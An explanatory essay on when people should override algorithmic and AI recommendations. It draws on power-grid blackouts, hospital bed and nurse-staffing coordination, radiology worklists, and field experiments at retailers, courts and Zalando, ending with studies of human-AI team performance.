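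NESO is also rebuilding its forecasts of national demand with machine learning. Problems with moving its computer systems delayed the new models, and in July 2026 its day-ahead forecasts were wrong by an average of 813 MW, against a five-year average of 525 MW for that month. An engineer who distrusts a forecast can overrule it without permission by keeping more capacity available than it requires, though this may later be counted as a skip.

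In another project, NESO is building machine-learning models that predict which instructions the control room will issue, so that analysts can see which conditions drive its decisions. It has so far judged large language models unsuitable because they were not yet mature enough with data that change over time. If the models work, analysts could use them to find where engineers regularly depart from the cheapest plan and what the plan may be missing. But a future system built on these models could also reproduce the engineers' mistakes along with their knowledge.

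British engineers, like those using the GridOptions tool in the Netherlands, still decide what to dispatch. But one command can send hundreds of instructions, more than anyone has time to check individually, so in practice the engineers can probably only accept the batch, change the settings or go back to dispatching by hand. Many battery owners also use algorithms, with varying amounts of human supervision, so much of the re-trading behind full lines is between programs.

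### Ohio in 2003

A skip costs money. In an emergency, engineers may have to shed load, which means disconnecting some customers on purpose to save the supply to the rest.

On 14 August 2003 a blackout cut off power to about 50 million people in the north-eastern and midwestern United States and Ontario. According to the 2004 final report of the joint US–Canada task force that investigated it, the trouble began around Cleveland and Akron, where the utility FirstEnergy ran the grid. Its alarm software failed at 2:14 p.m., and the operators didn't notice. Between 3:05 and 3:41 three major lines sagged into overgrown trees and disconnected. Their current moved onto smaller lines, which began to fail. Shortly before 4:06 another major line disconnected, and within minutes the failure had spread across several states and into Canada.

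The task force concluded that shedding 1,500 MW of load around Cleveland and Akron before that last major line failed could have prevented the wider blackout. FirstEnergy's operators did not order it, and the blackout cut off 61,800 MW of load.

The break-even rule from the single-track example implies that the operators should have shed load if they thought the chance of a wider collapse was above 2.4%. Shedding load needlessly would have lost 1,500 MW, while shedding it when the danger was real would have reduced the loss by 60,300 MW. This calculation assumes that each megawatt disconnected is equally bad and that the outages last equally long.

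Without alarms, the operators did not understand how weak their system had become. They had little idea that they needed to shed load, so their authority to do it was of no use. They also needed to know roughly where the network was failing, because disconnecting 1,500 MW in New York would not have relieved the lines in Ohio, but they didn't need to work out a whole new plan for the network.

### Spain and Portugal in 2025

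On 28 April 2025, engineers acted to reduce swings in power flow and voltage on the Iberian grid, and some of their actions made a different problem worse. The swings began shortly after noon. Swings like these can grow until parts of a grid separate from each other. The control room in Spain reduced exports to France, changed the operating mode of a direct-current link between the two countries and switched lines back into service to strengthen the network's connections.

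The European expert panel that investigated the blackout found in its 2026 final report that these measures damped the oscillations but also raised the voltage. Long lines that carry little power push the voltage up. Reducing exports lowered the load on the lines, and reconnecting lines put more of them in service. Many wind and solar plants did not help hold the voltage down because they were running in a mode that does not respond to voltage.

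At about 12:33 generators began to disconnect. Some had been helping to hold the voltage down, so each loss raised it further and caused more generators to disconnect. All of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power in less than half a minute. No person could have diagnosed and stopped the cascade in that time. The engineers had to make any useful decisions earlier, while they were still dealing with the oscillations.

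The engineers used standard remedies for the fault they faced, but, as in the single-track example, fixing one problem made another worse. It would be unfair to say that they caused the blackout, because the panel blamed a combination of causes, including weak voltage control.

Load shedding was not a remedy here either. Automatic relays disconnected customers as frequency fell to preset levels in the final seconds, but by then it was too late to save the system. Disconnecting customers also reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise voltage further. In Ohio, where lines were overloaded and voltage was low, load shedding would have helped.

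### Why generators may not simply switch themselves off

A generator's owner has good reason to disconnect when voltage or frequency becomes abnormal, because staying connected may wreck the machine. If many generators disconnect at once, the grid loses the power it needs to recover. More than 500 generating units shut down during the 2003 blackout.

Ride-through rules deal with this by setting the voltage and frequency range in which a plant must stay connected, and how long it must do so. The network's own protection might clear the fault causing a deep voltage dip within a fraction of a second, so plants have to tolerate the dip for that long. Beyond the limits, they may disconnect to avoid damage.

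Germany's solar installations show how much the settings matter. Its rules once required small installations to disconnect as soon as the frequency reached 50.2 Hz, just above normal. This was harmless while there were few of them. By the early 2010s there were so many that a slight rise in frequency on a sunny day could have disconnected far more than the 3,000 MW that continental Europe kept in reserve for a sudden loss. As in the Flash Crash, the danger was that everyone would stop at once. Germany had to make owners change the settings.

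Ride-through rules prevent generators from disconnecting to protect themselves, so the rules need limits. A large generator damaged by staying connected too long may take months to repair, and operators will need it to restore supply after a blackout. The Spanish case also shows that the rules have to cover high voltage as well as voltage dips. In 2025 US regulators approved a ride-through standard specifically for solar, wind and battery plants, whose behaviour in a fault depends largely on software settings.

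### Who may order load shedding

Reliability standards from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which are mandatory in the United States, give the decision to the control room. They require transmission operators, which run the high-voltage network in each area, to act to keep it reliable, either directly or by instructing others. A power plant or local utility must comply with such an instruction unless doing so is physically impossible or would breach safety, equipment or legal limits.

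Emergency plans must also provide for manual load shedding that operators can carry out quickly enough to help. The plans have to limit the overlap with automatic schemes, because when an operator disconnects a district assigned to automatic relays, those relays have less load left to shed.

Formal authority to cut power may not be enough to make operators use it. An operator who blacks out part of a city faces angry customers at once, and nobody sees the larger blackout that was prevented. The 2003 task force therefore recommended protecting operators from liability and retaliation when they shed load under approved guidelines.

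Britain's grid came under this kind of pressure during a heatwave in the week of 22 June 2026, when wind was low, demand was high and gas generation was short. NESO's *Management of frequency during extreme weather (week commencing 22 June)* states that frequency left its normal range but stayed within the legal limits of 49.5 to 50.5 Hz, that no lines were overloaded and that no customers lost supply. Energy Live News, however, reported that flows had broken several transmission limits. Both accounts could be right, because NESO sets transmission limits low enough for the network to survive the next fault, so a flow can exceed one without overloading a line.

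Whistleblowers alleged that corporate affairs staff had urged the control room not to take certain stabilising actions, to protect NESO's reputation, and had used documents that kept no record of these interventions. According to NESO (2026), its legal director asked the law firm Eversheds Sutherland to investigate independently on 9 July. Ofgem, the regulator, separately ordered a review of the week's events, including the control room's decisions (*Regulatory review of the operation and management of the electricity system*). If the allegations are true, the engineers had the authority and information they needed to act, but came under pressure from colleagues who had no part in running the grid.

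## What happens when hospital staff depart from a central schedule?

Hospital wards depend on each other because they share beds, operating rooms and staff. A bed manager places patients across all the wards, schedulers set the order and length of operations, and a staffing office moves nurses to where it expects to need them. In radiology, software queues scans for radiologists, the doctors who read them. In most hospitals that researchers have studied, AI predicts things such as how long an operation will take, and people or simpler software make the plan.

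Suppose a charge nurse on a surgical ward decides at 11 a.m. not to send a patient home as planned, because the patient is dizzy when standing. The patient who leaves the operating room at noon then has no bed and stays in the recovery area. If recovery is full, the next operation can't start, and a surgeon, an anaesthetist and several nurses wait. The charge nurse may be right to keep the first patient, but can't see most of the delay that follows.

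### Radiologists who choose their own order

In *Discretionary Task Ordering*, Ibanez, Clark and colleagues studied 2.4 million scans at a practice where radiologists were expected to read cases in order of arrival. They counted a deviation whenever a radiologist read a case other than the first in the queue. Radiologists deviated more often when the queue was long or varied, and as they gained experience. They tended to pick scans they expected to finish quickly or that were similar to the one they had just read.

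A simple comparison of reading times could mislead, because radiologists might skip ahead mainly when they are tired or the work is hard. The practice assigned cases to queues at random, so quick readers did not get easier work. To account for radiologists' choices about when to skip ahead, Ibanez and colleagues used the other cases in the queue as an instrument, something that changes the chance of a deviation but should not otherwise affect how long the chosen scan takes. For example, a radiologist is more likely to skip ahead when a quick chest X-ray is waiting behind a long scan. The method fails if the waiting cases affect reading speed in some other way, such as by distracting the radiologist.

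The table gives percentages for a radiologist new to the practice, calculated from one set of estimates in the study's online appendix. The estimates adjust for scan type, number of images and each radiologist's usual speed.

| What the radiologist reads next | Reading time compared with an ordinary case at the front of the queue |
|---|---|
| The first case, which happens to resemble the last one | 1% shorter |
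| A later case, chosen because it resembles the last one | 5% longer |
| A later case that is neither similar nor the quickest | 8% longer |
| A later case, chosen because it should be the quickest | 14% longer |

Radiologists save a little time when similar cases happen to arrive together, but looking for such cases takes more time than it saves. The radiologists were departing from order of arrival, which nobody had optimised, so the loss can't come from disrupting a carefully designed schedule. Much of it is probably the time spent choosing cases.

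The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Ibanez and colleagues' basic estimate was only about 5% when they allowed for differences between hospitals. The effect also shrinks with practice, from 8% for a beginner to about 5% after 100,000 cases. Pearson, in *Rads who march to their own worklist beat cost their practices time*, reports an overall figure of 13% and a saving of 2,494 hours a year if nobody had deviated.

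Those hours don't show whether the deviations were good for patients. Reading a suspected stroke first is worth a few lost minutes. But radiologists may also change the order for reasons of their own. A second study covered 2.1 million scans read by 115 radiologists who worked remotely for 62 hospitals, according to Medical Xpress (2023). Their pay depended on the number and type of scans they read, and they appeared to put better-paid scans ahead of more urgent ones, Radiology Business reported. In Alonso and colleagues' model, these radiologists would count as biased towards their own division, which weakens the case for letting them set the order.

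One way to discourage radiologists from picking easy cases is to change how they are paid. Some practices use AI to estimate how complex a scan is and credit radiologists in minutes of work, which removes much of the reward for picking those cases. Health Imaging's *How to prevent cherry picking on radiology worklists* describes one such practice.

Software can also assign each scan and still let the radiologist decline it. At a practice described by the RSNA Daily Bulletin (2021), the assigned radiologist read 91% of scans. After the practice began assigning scans this way, average turnaround fell from 83 minutes to 59 for urgent scans and barely changed for others, from 142 to 144. Other changes may have helped, since this is a before-and-after comparison. The radiologist who presented the results advised against forcing colleagues to read scans they aren't comfortable with. In one such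 system, according to Radiology Today, a scan that the first radiologist doesn't read in time goes to a wider group of specialists and eventually to everyone qualified. Declining a scan there stops the assignment, and the software then finds another reader.

### Patients placed outside their specialty's ward

When the cardiology ward is full, a bed manager may put a heart patient in a free orthopaedic bed. Hospitals call this off-service placement. It looks like a good use of beds if the manager counts only the patients still waiting for one.

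*Quality of care and outcomes in internal medicine patients bedspaced to noninternal medicine units* (2021) compared 6,534 patients on other specialties' wards with 15,985 on medical wards. In the raw figures, the off-service patients had shorter average stays (4.1 days against 6.2) and a lower rate of death in hospital (2.6% against 3.3%), probably because staff choose healthier patients to send elsewhere.

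In *Capacity Pooling in Hospitals*, Song, Tucker and colleagues used instrumental variables to correct for this selection at a large US teaching hospital, where 19.6% of medical and surgical patients were off service. Being off service lengthened the rest of a patient's stay by 22.8% and made readmission within 30 days 13.1% more likely. It had no significant effect on deaths in hospital or on calls to the emergency response team. INFORMS (2019) reported that the extra days filled about 11 beds year-round, so a practice meant to relieve crowding also added to it.

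Stays were longer mainly because doctors had further to go to reach patients outside their home ward. A mismatch with the nurses' specialty did not seem to matter. An orthopaedic charge nurse who refuses a heart patient because "we don't do hearts" may therefore be resisting a placement that would lengthen the patient's stay, but for the wrong reason. INFORMS advises choosing the nearest free bed over one on a clinically similar ward. A central coordinator could follow that advice if its designers had it minimise walking distance too.

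Suppose a patient needs five more days in hospital and a bed on the right ward will be free in six hours. Moving the patient to an off-service ward now would add about 27 hours to the stay (22.8% of five days), so waiting would use less bed time. But the patient would spend those six hours in the emergency department, where waiting carries its own risks and may hold up ambulances, so a wait of less than 27 hours is not necessarily safe.

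Off-service placement also seems to lengthen stays for patients who are in the right ward. Lim, Song and Yang (2024), in *The Spillover Effects of Capacity Pooling in Hospitals*, found that these patients' stays lengthen by 10.9% when the share of off-service patients rises by ten percentage points. If 100 patients would each stay five days on the right ward, and the number off service rises from 10 to 20, the ten who move stay a combined 11 days longer. On these figures, the 80 who remain in the right ward stay a combined 44 days longer, which is four-fifths of the extra days.

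That estimate is less reliable than the one for the moved patients, because busy periods both push patients off service and slow everyone's care. Lim and colleagues separated the two effects with statistical corrections that depend on assumptions about the data. If the true effect is even half as large as they estimate, though, a bed manager who considers one placement at a time will miss most of the harm it does.

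Dinerstein points out in *For Hospitalized Patients, It's Location, Location, Location* that nurses, not an algorithm, placed the patients in the first of these two studies, and credits them with finding everyone a bed without apparent harm to acute care. The results are therefore evidence about pooling, not about software. Software that moved patients without the nurses' judgment of which patients could safely be moved might do worse.

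Cordier (2026), in *Optimizing Patient Placement in Normal Care Units*, modelled a coordinator that weighs specialisation against crowding. The data cover 74,355 heart, stroke and cancer patients at five Swiss university hospitals, each placed in either an internal medicine ward or a surgical one. The median day has 29 patients to place, which gives about 537 million combinations, and each placement changes how crowded the wards are for everyone else. The death rate is about 3%, and Cordier's best policy would save about 3.7 more lives per 1,000 patients without adding beds or staff.

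That gain is the model's own prediction, not a result from a hospital that used the policy, and the predictions are shaky. One of Cordier's methods puts average survival 6.7 percentage points lower in internal medicine than in surgery, and another puts it 6.8 points higher. Cordier's instrument, days with many emergency admissions, is also open to doubt because such days may harm patients directly by leaving nurses less time for each. Cordier adjusted for the number of patients on each ward, but that may not remove the problem entirely. The study shows how a coordinator could weigh the trade-off, but it gives little reason yet to overrule a ward that objects.

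### The Bradford command centre

Bradford Royal Infirmary, an 800-bed hospital in northern England, opened a command centre in November 2019. Up to 30 staff work in one room with eight large screens that show free beds, delayed transfers, patients whose condition is worsening and patients outside their specialty's ward. The software works in advisory mode. It raises alerts, some from simple rules and some potentially from machine learning, and people decide what to do about them.

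Johnson, McCrorie and colleagues (2024), in *Implementing an artificial intelligence command centre in the NHS*, compared Bradford with a similar hospital in Huddersfield, 15 miles away. They analysed patient records from January 2018 to August 2021 to see whether trends changed when the command centre opened. They also spent 72 hours observing the command centre and interviewed 15 staff at Bradford and four at Huddersfield. The study was publicly funded, but three of its ten authors were based at a research institute in the Bradford hospital.

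The study found no significant change in patient flow or safety attributable to the technology. Deaths and readmissions fell at Bradford, but the pandemic began within months of the centre opening and changed who came to hospital and how staff treated them. Huddersfield staff had also visited Bradford and copied parts of the centre, so Huddersfield was no longer a clean comparison. The study can't rule out a benefit or a harm. Staff were positive, and many thought the gains came more from how they had adapted to the technology than from the technology itself.

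Hospitals and suppliers have claimed much larger improvements. Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore, which opened a command centre with GE Healthcare in 2016, reported that it was assigning beds to emergency patients 30% faster and had cut delays in moving patients out of operating rooms by 70%. Like Norfolk Southern's figures, these are based on comparing an organisation with its own past. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from reorganising the work at the same time rather than from the room and its screens, a problem noted in the literature that Johnson and colleagues reviewed.

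The observations are more informative about override than the statistics. Staff in the centre kept telephoning wards because they could not rely on the screens. At one meeting a senior clinician found 24 patients whose expected discharge date had passed and 62 who had no date, so the forecast of free beds had to be wrong. When the screen showed an empty bed while patients waited, staff checked the notes or rang the ward to ask why nobody had used it.

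Wards sometimes refused patients. A senior clinician said that ward staff would usually tell the centre, "I genuinely can't take this patient, acuity's too high". Acuity means how sick the ward's patients are. Staff at the centre would check the ward's early warning scores, which combine measurements such as pulse and breathing rate. If only one patient had a high score, they would ask whether the ward staff meant that their patients needed a lot of washing, feeding and lifting. Depending on the answer, the centre could send a nurse or a care assistant.

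Each side in that exchange understood part of the problem. The score left out much of the nurses' work, but "too sick" misdescribed the problem and would have led the centre to send the wrong help. Even so, some frontline staff felt that the centre was watching them and feared unwelcome interventions. A matron at Huddersfield wanted the centre there to be a place where ward staff could disagree and explain why.

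### Predicting how long operations take

An operating room runs its cases in sequence, so a bad estimate for one affects the later ones. If three operations have two-hour slots from 8 a.m. and the first takes two and a half hours, the next two patients each wait half an hour and the last operation ends at 2:30 p.m. Three-hour slots would avoid the waits, but if each operation took two hours, the room would stand idle for an hour after each one.

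In 2021 Christopher Strömblad and colleagues published a randomised trial at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer centre in New York, that used machine learning to predict the length of colorectal and gynaecological operations. Physician's Weekly reported that better predictions shortened patients' waits without making surgeons wait longer between cases. Longer slots alone would also have shortened patients' waits, but surgeons would have waited longer.

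Later models have gone into daily use. In one US health system, a model covering 33,815 operations predicted the length of 5.9% more cases to within 20% than human schedulers did. It underestimated 11.2% fewer cases but overestimated 5.3% more, so some of its advantage came from allowing more time. Schedulers who worked with the model's predictions improved by only 3.4% on the first measure. They may have made some predictions worse by changing them, though the figures don't show which changes helped.

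Another model reduced the average error to 40 minutes, from 52 minutes for the estimates built into the hospital's record system. That comparison was between two programs, and an error of 40 minutes leaves plenty of room for a surgeon to improve the estimate. A surgeon may know, for example, that scar tissue from an earlier operation will slow the work. As in the single-track example, reporting this early is usually better than running over without warning.

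### Severity scores and nurse staffing

Hospitals also use software to score how much care each patient needs and use the scores to decide how many nurses a ward gets. National Nurses United, the largest US nurses' union, surveyed more than 2,300 nurses in early 2024. About half said their employer used software to score severity, and over two-thirds of those said the scores did not match their own assessments. They thought the software missed needs such as teaching a patient to manage an illness or calming a frightened family. The union is campaigning on the issue and surveyed mainly its own members, so these shares may not hold for all nurses. But the early warning score at Bradford had the same kind of gap, since it left out washing and lifting.

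In October 2025 Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to protect health workers who override AI in patient care (U.S. Congress' *Right to Override Act* (2025)). Markey spoke of nurses who need a superior's permission to overrule clinical software, MeriTalk reported. The bill would require employers to permit timely overrides, train staff and set up a committee that includes labour representatives, according to PolicySoup's *Right to Override Act* (2025). It would also forbid employers to punish clinicians for overriding, and the federal health department's Office for Civil Rights would help enforce it, according to LegisTrack's *Right to Override Act* (2025). The Senate sent the bill to committee the day it was introduced.

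The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Senator Markey Introduces Legislation Requiring Human Oversight of Health Care Decisions* (2025) describes a right to override systems that recommend clinical decisions, such as diagnoses and treatments, but it is less clear whether that right extends to staffing. A severity score that guides one patient's treatment fits the description well, while a plan that uses the same score to move a nurse to another ward fits it less easily. Nurses' complaints about a "robot boss" are closer to the staffing question. A union leader voiced them in support of a separate bill (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Senators Markey and Schatz Introduce No Robot Bosses Act*).

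Managers can reply that somebody has to answer for the patients whom no ward has accepted yet. A senior clinician at Bradford told Johnson and colleagues that the centre's main benefit was having someone responsible for every transfer in the hospital, not just for one patient on one ward. When a ward refuses a patient, it protects the patients it already has, but the refused patient is still in the emergency department. The bed studies support the managers up to a point, since they show serious harm that staff on a single ward cannot see. But they also show that central bed managers overlook that harm, because central placement put the patients in distant wards.

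The two claims conflict less if nurses control the score and the centre controls the spare staff. Suppose the hospital has one spare nurse, and the software estimates that ward A needs 30 hours of care and ward B needs 34, so it would send the nurse to B. Ward A's charge nurse knows that a confused patient there keeps climbing out of bed and needs another 8 hours of watching. The charge nurse overrides the estimate for A, raising it to 38, and the software then sends the spare nurse to A.

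This works only if wards report honestly. If B also adds 8 hours without good reason, its figure rises to 42 and it gets the nurse. Wards that compete for staff have an incentive to do this, much as divisional managers exaggerate to headquarters in Alonso and colleagues' model. The centre can check, but it needs more than the scores. When a coordinator at Bradford suggested moving a staff member who was watching a patient at risk of falling, the site matron first wanted to know whether the patient had settled, and they walked to the ward to look.

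California limits the argument by setting a minimum number of nurses. On general medical and surgical wards, a hospital may give each nurse no more than five patients, and a severity score can raise the number of nurses required but not lower it below that minimum. The rule resembles the border limits that Corman and colleagues set between dispatching areas, since the staffing office can plan freely as long as it meets the minimum. The office loses some flexibility on a night when one ward's patients are all nearly well and another's are not.

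Judgements about a single patient are harder to hand over to a score. While observers were visiting Bradford's emergency department, a shift leader told the matron about a patient whose vital signs were within acceptable limits but who did not look well. Shortly afterwards the patient was in intensive care and staff expected the worst. One case can't show how often such impressions are right, and the observers had no count of worrying patients who turned out to be fine. But examining such a patient sooner takes only a few minutes of a doctor's time, so it is worth doing even if most alarms are false. Giving that patient the last intensive care bed is a different decision, because someone else in the hospital may need it more.

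## How well do people choose which recommendations to override?

The break-even rule needs a value for p, the chance that the person who overrides is right. Control room records rarely show this, because nobody sees what would have happened under the rejected instruction. Better evidence comes from shops, a warehouse operator and a city court, where researchers could compare decisions with and without the override.

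### When people know something the software doesn't

A US chain of car-parts stores used software to recommend which slow-selling parts each store should stop stocking. The software used local car registrations, the weather and each part's sales history. The company's buyers rejected more than half of the recommendations and kept those parts on the shelves.

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, tested whether the buyers were right. For 12 months the company honoured their overrides in some stores and ignored them in others, chosen at random. The overrides reduced profit by 5.77%. But for parts new to the market, they raised it by more than 23%, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021).

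The buyers had useful local information about a small group of products, the new parts, which had no sales history for the software to learn from. While a car is under warranty, its owner usually gets parts through a dealer, who buys from the manufacturer, so manufacturers see demand before the stores do. Buyers hear about that demand from their suppliers. But most parts were mature or declining, and the buyers lost money by overriding the software on many of those.

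In a later experiment, merchants at a spare-parts chain adjusted the software's demand forecast, and the software then worked out what to stock. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025) found in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* that profit was 4.92% higher than under the software alone. The merchants' role resembles that of the dispatcher who reports that a train is late and lets the coordinator plan again. However, the two experiments didn't test the methods side by side, so differences in the software or the products may explain why profit rose in this experiment but fell in the earlier one.

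The 24 merchants in the later experiment were hardly selective about which forecasts they changed. Among established products, they changed 82% of the forecasts for high earners and 79% for low earners. Changes to the tenth of products that had earned the most produced about two-thirds of the net gain. In three of the four lowest-earning tenths, the changes seem to have reduced profit.

Good information doesn't guarantee a good override. Suppose the software forecasts sales of 10 and the true figure will be 14. A merchant who hears that demand is rising and adds 6 reduces the error from 4 to 2, but one who adds 9 increases it to 5. A correction in the right direction helps only if it is less than twice the size of the error. In Kesavan and colleagues' data, the merchants' changes added 2,361 units of variance, a measure of squared error, and removed 4,130. The changes reduced error overall,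 but the noise they introduced offset more than half of the benefit of the merchants' knowledge.

Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that people's changes typically improved forecasts for only just over half of the products. Upward changes were more likely to make forecasts worse, while downward changes, especially large ones, usually improved them. People may make some upward changes to tell colleagues what they want to hear. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* found that managers at one large retailer improved forecasts when data were scarce or conditions uncertain, but made them worse when stakeholders pressured them or they had the wrong incentives.

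### Overrides that come from difficulty or habit

At the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba, software tells workers which items to pack in which box, and in what order. Workers deviated from its instructions for 5.8% of packages, which made packing take longer. Sun and colleagues, in *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription*, distinguished two causes. In an "information deviation", the worker knows something the software doesn't and has a better solution, perhaps because a coat will squash flat. In a "complexity deviation", the worker can't or won't carry out the instruction exactly, perhaps because the items fit the small box in only one arrangement.

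Sun and colleagues then trained software to predict which packages workers would move to a larger box, and used the predictions to adjust the instructions for those packages in advance. Alibaba randomly assigned orders to the old or the new system. For the targeted packages, the share that workers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%.

The time saving is large for such a small change in behaviour. If all of it came from the 5.7% of packages that workers no longer moved, each of those would have had to take nearly 80% less time to pack. Much of the saving therefore probably came from packages that workers would previously have squeezed into the small box as told, which means the old instructions slowed workers down even when they followed them. Anyone judging the instructions by compliance would have counted those packages as successes.

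Sun and colleagues' experiment doesn't give a value for p, because it never blocked an override. But it shows that a high override rate can be a reason to fix the plan. This may also apply to the German dispatchers who had to telephone before they could follow a recommendation.

People also override recommendations out of habit. In 2010, the fashion retailer Zara introduced software to recommend clearance prices, after it raised revenue by almost 6% in a pilot. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, found that managers kept using their old rule of thumb, which focused on how soon stock would run out, although their goal was revenue. In countries where Zara owned the shops, managers also overrode the software more often when they had more prices to set. Franchise managers showed a weak tendency to do the opposite.

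Zara then added the expected revenue to the managers' screens. That had no significant effect until the company also gave them a reference figure for comparison. Franchise managers' compliance then rose by 9.5 percentage points, from 46.4%. Similarly, showing railway dispatchers the network delay in train-minutes may do little to make them consider it unless they can tell whether the number is high.

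### Skill concentrated in a few people

Bail judges decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. In one large mid-Atlantic US city, software scores the risk that a defendant will miss court or be arrested again, and recommends release or detention. Judges overrode about 12% of the recommendations to release and more than half of those to detain.

A judge who releases fewer people will usually see less misconduct, even without any skill at predicting it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, therefore compared each judge with the software at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 of 100 defendants, they compared that group with the 80 the software rated safest. The judge will have detained some of the software's 80, so nobody knows how those defendants would have behaved. But the court assigned cases to judges more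 or less at random, so the researchers could estimate their misconduct rate from similar defendants whom more lenient judges had released.

On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points. Ninety per cent of judges did worse than the software, and nearly 70% would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

The other 10% of judges did better than the software. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so neither override rates nor case types would have identified them. They had about as many years of experience but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey by Angelova and colleagues, the skilled judges put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the others put more on demographic factors such as race.

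The less skilled judges also overreacted to uninformative events. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent offence, they detained more low-risk defendants in unrelated cases. A dispatcher who has just had a near miss could likewise be too cautious at every junction for the rest of the shift.

The judges had less local information than most frontline operators do. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes, whereas a charge nurse can look at the patient. Some judges may also have had aims other than preventing misconduct, but the law didn't allow this, and the results were similar for several definitions of misconduct and for different groups of defendants.

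A person's choice to override can also depend on who will take the blame. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a natural experiment in which judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge, as well as adding information. A judge who releases someone on the software's advice may, for example, expect less criticism if the release goes wrong, and so may follow advice that seems mistaken.

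### Predicting which overrides will help

At Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer, software sets a discount for each product in each country, and managers can override it with a lower price. This is default execution. Managers' overrides set about 7% of daily prices. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments that tested these overrides. Three of its four authors worked for Zalando.

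They first ranked the proposed overrides by comparing the profit margin the software predicted at the manager's price with the margin it predicted at its own price. The first experiment covered the lower-ranked half, about 33,000 products in 12 countries. For 15 days, Zalando blocked these overrides for randomly chosen groups of products, without telling the managers who had proposed them. Blocking the overrides raised prices by 30%, reduced sales by 65% and increased profit by 237%. The percentage increase in profit was probably so large because these products were making almost no profit at the managers' prices.

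The second experiment covered 650,000 products in eight countries and blocked every override for 13 days. This had no significant effect on profit overall. Blocking the higher-ranked half of the overrides reduced profit, while blocking the lower-ranked half appeared to increase it, though that increase could have been chance. The managers' good and bad overrides roughly cancelled out, and the software's ranking separated many of them in advance.

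One weakness of the managers' prices was that they applied to every country, while the software could set a different price in each. If a coat sold badly in Spain, a manager who cut its price there also cut it in Sweden, where it might have been selling well. But the managers knew about fashion trends that were hard to turn into data, which probably explains some of their successes.

A railway could rank dispatchers' overrides in a similar way, but the ranking would depend on the coordinator's own forecast. If the forecast doesn't include a maintenance crew on the track, an override to protect the crew will appear only to delay trains. Zalando could block an occasional good discount without losing much.

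### People and AI together

Laboratory experiments can measure how well a person alone, an AI alone and the two together perform the same task. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 such experiments. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems studied, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as in advisory mode.

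People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat people alone by 0.46, but where the AI was better, adding a person reduced its performance by 0.54.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one experiment that used the same design and equally accurate AI for different tasks.

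| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% correct | 73% correct | 69% correct |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% correct | 73% correct | 90% correct |

The hotel figures give a rough idea of p. For every 1,000 reviews, the AI alone got 730 right and people with AI got 690. If people overruled the AI on 200 of them (an invented number), they were right 80 times and wrong 120 times, so p would be 40%. If a right override gains as much as a wrong one loses, the break-even value is 50%, so these people should have overridden less often. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves.

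Newer AI hasn't changed the overall pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI, and collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. But in the 171 results that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, though those experiments may have differed in other ways. The agents could have misread some papers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

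These averages are discouraging for a person who reviews every instruction from a strong coordinator, but less so for a dispatcher who handles only what the coordinator can't see, because the dispatcher and the coordinator are then doing different work.

### Counting the same evidence twice

A person may misuse good advice because the AI's evidence overlaps with their own. Suppose a dispatcher has seen a track sensor reading that shows train B is on time, and the AI coordinator's plan relies on the same reading. The dispatcher treats the plan as independent confirmation and so counts one sensor twice. If a colleague then phones to report that B is late, the dispatcher gives the call too little weight and follows the plan.

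Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, worked out when this mistake makes advice harmful. In their model, people and AI each draw on a set of clues, and the overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. The person knows how reliable the AI is but ignores the overlap. The person's average squared error with the AI's help is

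1/T + 2λA/T²,

where A is the strength of the AI's information and T is the combined strength of the AI's information, the person's clues and general experience. The second term is the penalty for overlap.

Suppose the person has ten equally good clues with a combined strength of 1, and general experience is also worth 1. If the AI has three clues, two of which the person already has, then A is 0.3, T is 2.3, and the error is 0.43 + 0.08 = 0.51. The person alone would have an error of 0.50, so the advice slightly increases the error.

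| Clues the AI has | Error of the person alone | Error of the AI alone | Error of a person who ignores the overlap | Error of a person who allows for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, of which 2 shared | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| 9, of which 6 shared | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| 12, of which 8 shared | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.44 |

With nine clues, the AI adds enough new information to outweigh the double-counting. With twelve, the person still does better with the AI than without it, but the AI alone does even better. A person who allowed for the overlap would do best in every row.

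Amin and colleagues proved that advice from even a weak AI helps such a person if less than half of its information overlaps with theirs. If more than half overlaps, the AI helps only above a certain strength. With the strengths in this example, either the person alone or the AI alone always does better than the two together once the overlap exceeds 75%.

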